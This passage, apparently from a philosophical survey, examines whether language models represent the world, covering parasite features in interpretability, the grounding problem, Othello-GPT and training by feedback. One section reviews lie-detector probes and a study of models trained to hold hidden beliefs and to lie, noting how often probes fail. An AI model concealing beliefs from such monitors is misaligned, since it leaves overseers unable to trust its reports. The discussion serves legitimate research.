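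The count of 85 circuits may overstate the problem, since what a part can do alone isn't always what it does in the intact network. This doesn't apply to the 159 mappings, because the interventions tested those in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict and control a network. The result is more troubling for a realist about content, because if only a researcher's preference selects one of the 159 mappings, the contents that mapping assigns are observer-relative.

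### Which restrictions on mappings are principled?

Most researchers avoid the 2025 theorem's result by allowing only linear maps. In the experiments with names, linear maps scored almost perfectly only for a fully trained model. But Sutter and colleagues observe that this restriction assumes networks encode information linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

A better argument for linear maps is that later components of a network can read a linear combination of activations in a single step. Before comparing two sets of activations, an attention head multiplies each by fixed weights, and units in a multilayer perceptron also start by taking a weighted sum. If a variable shows up only after a long and complicated calculation, we have less reason to think the network has already represented it.

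But even if a component could read a variable, it may be that none does. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even linear maps can find variables the network doesn't use. They imagine an English language model with an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Suppose its activity g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another activity, n, controls the verb, which is "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1, so the verb is correctly "is".

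To test the false hypothesis that women take plural verbs, we can define new coordinates u = g and w = n − 1.5g, a reversible linear map. For the man, u is −1 and w is 0.5. If we replace his u with the woman's, which is 1, and keep his w, n becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and the model outputs "are", as the hypothesis predicts. Replacing the woman's u with the man's makes n equal to −4, so the verb stays "is", again as predicted. Both predictions succeed even though the model never uses g to choose a verb, because the new coordinates link g to n, which does determine the verb.

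Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One example is whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, a variable that researchers had considered plausible. Swapping this variable in Llama-3.1-8B changed the answers as the algorithm predicts. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't normally rely on those dimensions, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

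They also recognise a parasite by moving the model's state around the two dimensions and recording how the output changes. For a real feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the states from ordinary prompts already lie in the regions that produce those prompts' outputs. For a parasite, those states vary along one direction, while the output changes along a roughly perpendicular one.

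Other restrictions help less than one might hope:

- We could forbid maps that magnify small differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. But rotations don't lengthen vectors either, and *Parasite Features* includes a proof that rotations can find parasites under stricter conditions.
- We could require a map to work on new inputs. The complicated maps for the task with names failed this test when the new sentences contained different names, which exposed them as something like lookup tables. But the parasite features passed on examples that the researchers had held back.
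- We could require each variable to have its own part of the network. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't tell us where a variable is represented, so this adds something. Yet the extra unit in the example has a perfectly definite location.
- We could prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that we should reject a quite different account because it involves one more unit.

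The most principled restriction is that the map should pick out a difference that the network's own components respond to when nobody is intervening. This is a version of Shea's requirement that processing be sensitive to a relation, and it doesn't depend on what a researcher finds convenient. The attention heads that compare positions in a line meet this restriction, since we can see from their weights what they respond to. The restriction is harder to apply when we can't yet trace the components that use a state, as in the step that produces the sum of two numbers.

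### Probes for belief

Some researchers hope to find out what a language model believes by training a probe to distinguish its activations for true statements from those for false ones. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) provides three useful criteria for assessing such probes. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

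*Use and usability* (2026) explains why information isn't enough. Someone who puts on glasses that shift the whole scene sideways will at first reach to the wrong side of things. Their brain states still carry as much information about the scene as before, because each position still produces its own state, so information alone can't show that those states are wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be capable of error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success and failure. Dropping this criterion may be reasonable for representation in general, but the criterion seems essential for belief, because a state that could never be wrong about the facts would be a very odd sort of belief.

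The count of characters in a line meets all three criteria. Probes can read it, changing it changes where the model breaks the line, and it can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, into an ordinary sentence without making the line longer. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line ending also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. We know the line's actual length, so we can say the model got it wrong.

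The case for belief probes is much weaker. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two ways of training them and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example from ordinary statements to negated ones. They also argued that a probe may detect some other property that usually accompanies truth. Suppose we train a probe on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru". The first is true and the second false, but people also write the first more often. A probe that detected only how common a statement was would classify both correctly but misclassify a popular myth.

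Recent experiments support this worry. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of their answers. Many probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Many strongly tracked something else that correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely the answer was.

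A probe can't show that a model is lying unless we know what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and checked for these beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Probes worked better on more capable models when the models had merely been told to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

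These failures show that the probes often meet only the criterion of information, and sometimes carry information about the wrong property. They don't show that language models have no beliefs. Even a reliable probe wouldn't show whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's state along that direction and check whether the model then answers, plans and draws conclusions as though the statement had changed from true to false. A parasite feature might produce the expected answer in one kind of test, but it would be less likely to produce the right changes in all of them.

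## Whether text-trained models represent the world or only text

When a language model tracks the length of a line, it tracks a property of the text it receives. But a model that has learned only from text has never encountered a coconut, so it is unclear how any of its states could be about coconuts and not just about the word "coconut". *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment about an octopus.

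Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works well for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote this when A talked about ropes and nails. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has no idea what A is talking about.

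Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagine an octopus that learns language only by intercepting people's messages, and argue that it couldn't give useful advice about building a catapult or fending off a bear. When they asked GPT-2, an early language model, for help with the bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about both problems, so the octopus is a poor guide to what language models can do. But people have written a lot about bears, and good advice could come from patterns in that writing, so it doesn't settle what the models' states are about.

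### Matching words to things by their arrangement

Structural correspondence seemed to explain how the octopus could learn what words stand for, and Williams cites Anders Søgaard as having used it to answer the thought experiment. The octopus has never met the things that words stand for, but its states for the words might be arranged as the things are. That could be enough to work out which word goes with which thing. Suppose it has states for three unknown colour words, X, Y and Z, and the distance between states is 1 for X and Y, 3 for Y and Z, and 4 for X and Z. If red and orange differ by 1, orange and green by 3, and red and green by 4, the only pairing that fits is X with red, Y with orange and Z with green, and it can be found without anyone pointing at the colours.

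Colour became a standard test of this idea. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the activations for colour words in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. They used two methods of comparison and found a modest but statistically significant match with both. Words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", tended to produce similar activations.

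*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes related results. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, and it then did well at producing codes for other names. Another group found that simple linear maps could connect the activation spaces of 12 models trained only on text with those of 14 models trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such results arise because people write about the world, so patterns in their writing reflect its structure. For example, "red" may occur near "orange" more often than near "green".

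These matches are not trivial in Newman's sense, because the researchers decided in advance to compare distances between activations with distances between colours. But pairing the words with the colours requires access to both, and the octopus has only the words. Its states would also match three villages with the same spacing along a road, just as one map may match both Sydney and New York.

### Two matches at once

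Williams adds a more specific worry. He assumes that structural correspondences can give states content if a system exploits them, then asks what language models exploit. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model's states for colour words match the relations among colours.
2. The way people use colour words also matches the relations among colours.
3. The model's states might therefore match the colours only because they match how people use the words.
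4. If the match with word use explains the model's success, the match with colours is a by-product, and the states don't represent colours.
5. To find out which match explains success, we have to know what counts as success for the model, and that depends on its task.

A language model's representations can match text better than they match the world, because people tend not to mention what everyone knows. RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models* describes a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues of what 14 language models had learned about the colours of objects. For every type of object, the models' results correlated more closely with the colours that texts mention than with the colours that people judged the objects to have. Those models are old and small, but the results show that this mismatch can happen in practice.

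### When Poland moves its capital

Suppose a model correctly gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and then Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Few people hear the news at first, so most go on writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" too. Williams points out that whether this answer is still a success depends on how we describe the task.

| Task | What settles success | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
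|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | What people are likely to write | Success | Success |
| Name the capital | Which city is the capital | Success | Failure |

If we could choose any description we liked, the model's content would be observer-relative. Williams therefore relies on task functions and looks at which outcomes the model's training stabilised.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. True continuations are often probable, but the adjustment doesn't depend on whether they are true. If the passage repeats a common mistake, the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat it too. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable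 text.

Many models then learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the model further. The people giving feedback might look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A false answer tends to get a lower score because it is false, so Williams thinks this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

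This conclusion is a little too quick, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw". One could say that the model's task is to satisfy the raters, and that truth matters only when they recognise it. The beetle case raised a similar difficulty, since the sun helped the beetles only by warming the stones. Williams could reply that raters usually approve of a true answer because it is true, at least if they check. That reply is reasonable for questions like the capital of Poland in ordinary times, but much less so when the raters share a misconception about the subject.

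### From the task to the content

Knowing a model's task doesn't tell us what its states represent. A model that only predicts text might still use facts as a step towards its prediction. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage in the style of someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a country's real capital and then replace it with a plausible wrong one. It would succeed partly because some of its states matched real countries and capitals. Another model might produce the same passage using only patterns among words.

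Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a correspondence with the world or with word use, based on cases where the two differ. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activation space to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust it to match the common word pairs. The adjustment that improves performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits.

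The model's training determines how to measure the improvement. A model that has only learned to predict text does better when it gives more probability to what people actually write, while a model trained on human feedback does better when its answers are truer. Williams thinks there is more reason to expect a model trained on human feedback to exploit a match with the world, but it still has to pass the test.

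Chen and colleagues came closest to this experiment in a 2023 study of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find directions in the models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then shifted the states for cities towards or away from the right coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were, not how true. Williams also objects that they didn't test any rival correspondence, such as one with the place names that tend to occur together.

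Another problem is that if we move a model's state for Tokyo far enough, later components may treat it as the state for some other city. The model would then name the wrong country because it had the wrong city, even if it never used the relations among cities. Williams concludes only that learning from text alone doesn't prevent a model from representing the world. Nobody has yet shown that a particular model does so by exploiting a structural correspondence.

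### Contact through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view of human feedback without relying on structure. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols. Because language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version the vector grounding problem. They want to explain referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

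On one account, a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training selected the state because that information helped the system. The argument is that a language model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people can similarly think about enriched uranium because they have heard or read about it, though they have never been near any.

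Williams doubts that it will be easy to develop an account of how text carries information about the world, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby, but that doesn't matter if the information concerns what coconuts are like. If a thousand people write that coconuts are hard to open, they probably do so because coconuts are hard to open. The human case is still different, because people learn many of their words through direct contact with things, and a text-trained model learns none that way.

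For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to training that favours accurate answers, so the doubt about mistaken raters applies to their argument too. Their conditions resemble Dretske's conditions for detectors. If a language model meets them, some of its states may have content only in the way a detector's might, without the model using any relations among its states.

In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Researchers could read the board position from the model's activations with linear probes. When they edited the activations as though the disc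 on one square had changed colour, the model's predicted move changed to suit the altered board.

The Othello-GPT result is impressive for a system that has never had a board, but Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves so far determine the whole position, whereas writing about coconuts leaves out a great deal about them. Two people could even play Othello by letter without a board, so it is debatable whether the position is something outside the text at all. Millière and Buckner add that Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent model of the game. They consider it more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit correspondences with the real world.

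### Models of a corpus

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model*, grants that language models represent the world. He argues that their skill with language comes from modeling their corpus, the body of text they learned from, and not the human abilities that produced it. He bases this on how the models structure information. He holds that people need more than word order to understand a sentence, because they group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, like the branches of a tree. He thinks transformers can maintain an ordered list at best.

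In most language models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the states for the first few words of a sentence stay the same whatever comes next. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but a model has the same state for it in both. Klein infers that the model can't go back and attach the word to the correct branch. He admits that later tokens could carry information about the whole structure so far, but sees no obvious way for transformers to do this.

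This is the weakest step, because a model doesn't have to go back. When it reaches "need", it can draw on its state for "fish" and record at "need" that "fish" was a verb. Evidence also suggests that models are sensitive to more than word order. Millière and Buckner describe tests with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" although "cabinet" is closer than "keys". Models generally handle such cases well, and when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb could still make the two agree when many words separated them.

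Klein suggests that transformers might instead learn shortcuts for an automaton that could have produced the corpus. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes its state as it goes. Suppose one enters state A whenever it reads a 0 and state B whenever it reads a 1. A shortcut would be to replace every 0 with A and every 1 with B, which gives all the states at once without running the automaton.

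Even if Klein is right, the model's states might still represent things outside the text. An automaton that could continue news reports about Poland would probably need some state connected with Warsaw, and we would still have to ask whether it succeeds because that state matches the city or because it matches what people write. Klein says he is not entirely happy with the draft, though he stands by its general argument. He also limits the argument to simple models that only predict the next token, which excludes current chatbots.

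### Checked answers, images and actions

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before answering, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Bender and Koller discussed a related case in 2020. They argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to execute a program, because code alone doesn't show what programs do. Others pointed out that the code would include unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding".

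Training with checked answers makes a stronger case than human feedback that a model represents the world. A computer can run the code a model writes and use the result to adjust the model. If a popular way of writing a function is wrong, training selects against it, no matter how often people write it or what a rater believes. By Williams's standard, such a model has a task that depends on what programs actually do. This case is narrower than the one from human feedback, though, because no program can check most claims about ordinary things such as coconuts.

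Checking the final answer also does little to constrain the steps before it. Millière and Buckner report that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on nonsensical reasoning. We therefore can't use a model's written reasoning to determine what its internal states represent.

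Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show that adding images to a model's training may not be enough for it to represent the world. A device records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime, and a model learns from many such recordings to predict what comes next. The model would connect the word "coconut" with the look, weight and sound of coconuts, but it would be trained only to continue recordings. We could then ask whether its states represent coconuts or patterns in the recordings, just as we asked whether a text model's states represent colours or patterns in the use of colour words. Images can still fill some of the gaps in text, since a banana looks yellow in a photograph even if nobody mentions its colour.

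Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't automatically help either. If the model only translates instructions into commands for a separate controller, its own states may be the same as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series more interesting. These learn from images, language, and the robot's body positions and movements together, so training can select states because they help the robot change the world in a certain way.

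How far a model's representations concern the world, rather than only recordings of it, depends on what its training rewards. A robot that learns only to imitate recorded movements is much like a model that continues recordings. If the recorded movement knocks over a cup, the robot does what its training rewards by knocking one over in the same way. If a robot's training instead depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf, its standard of success concerns the cup. That robot might still divide up the world differently from us. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of such systems are partly alien, because their states track whatever mattered for prediction, reward or control, which may not match human concepts.

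When agents use tools, it is no longer clear which system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the language model, a planning component and the whole system of model, memory and tools as candidates. Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and an agent searches the web, finds an official announcement and answers "Kraków". Without the search, the same language model would still answer "Warsaw". The agent as a whole gets the answer right, but partly because of a page of text that the model has just processed and will not retain.
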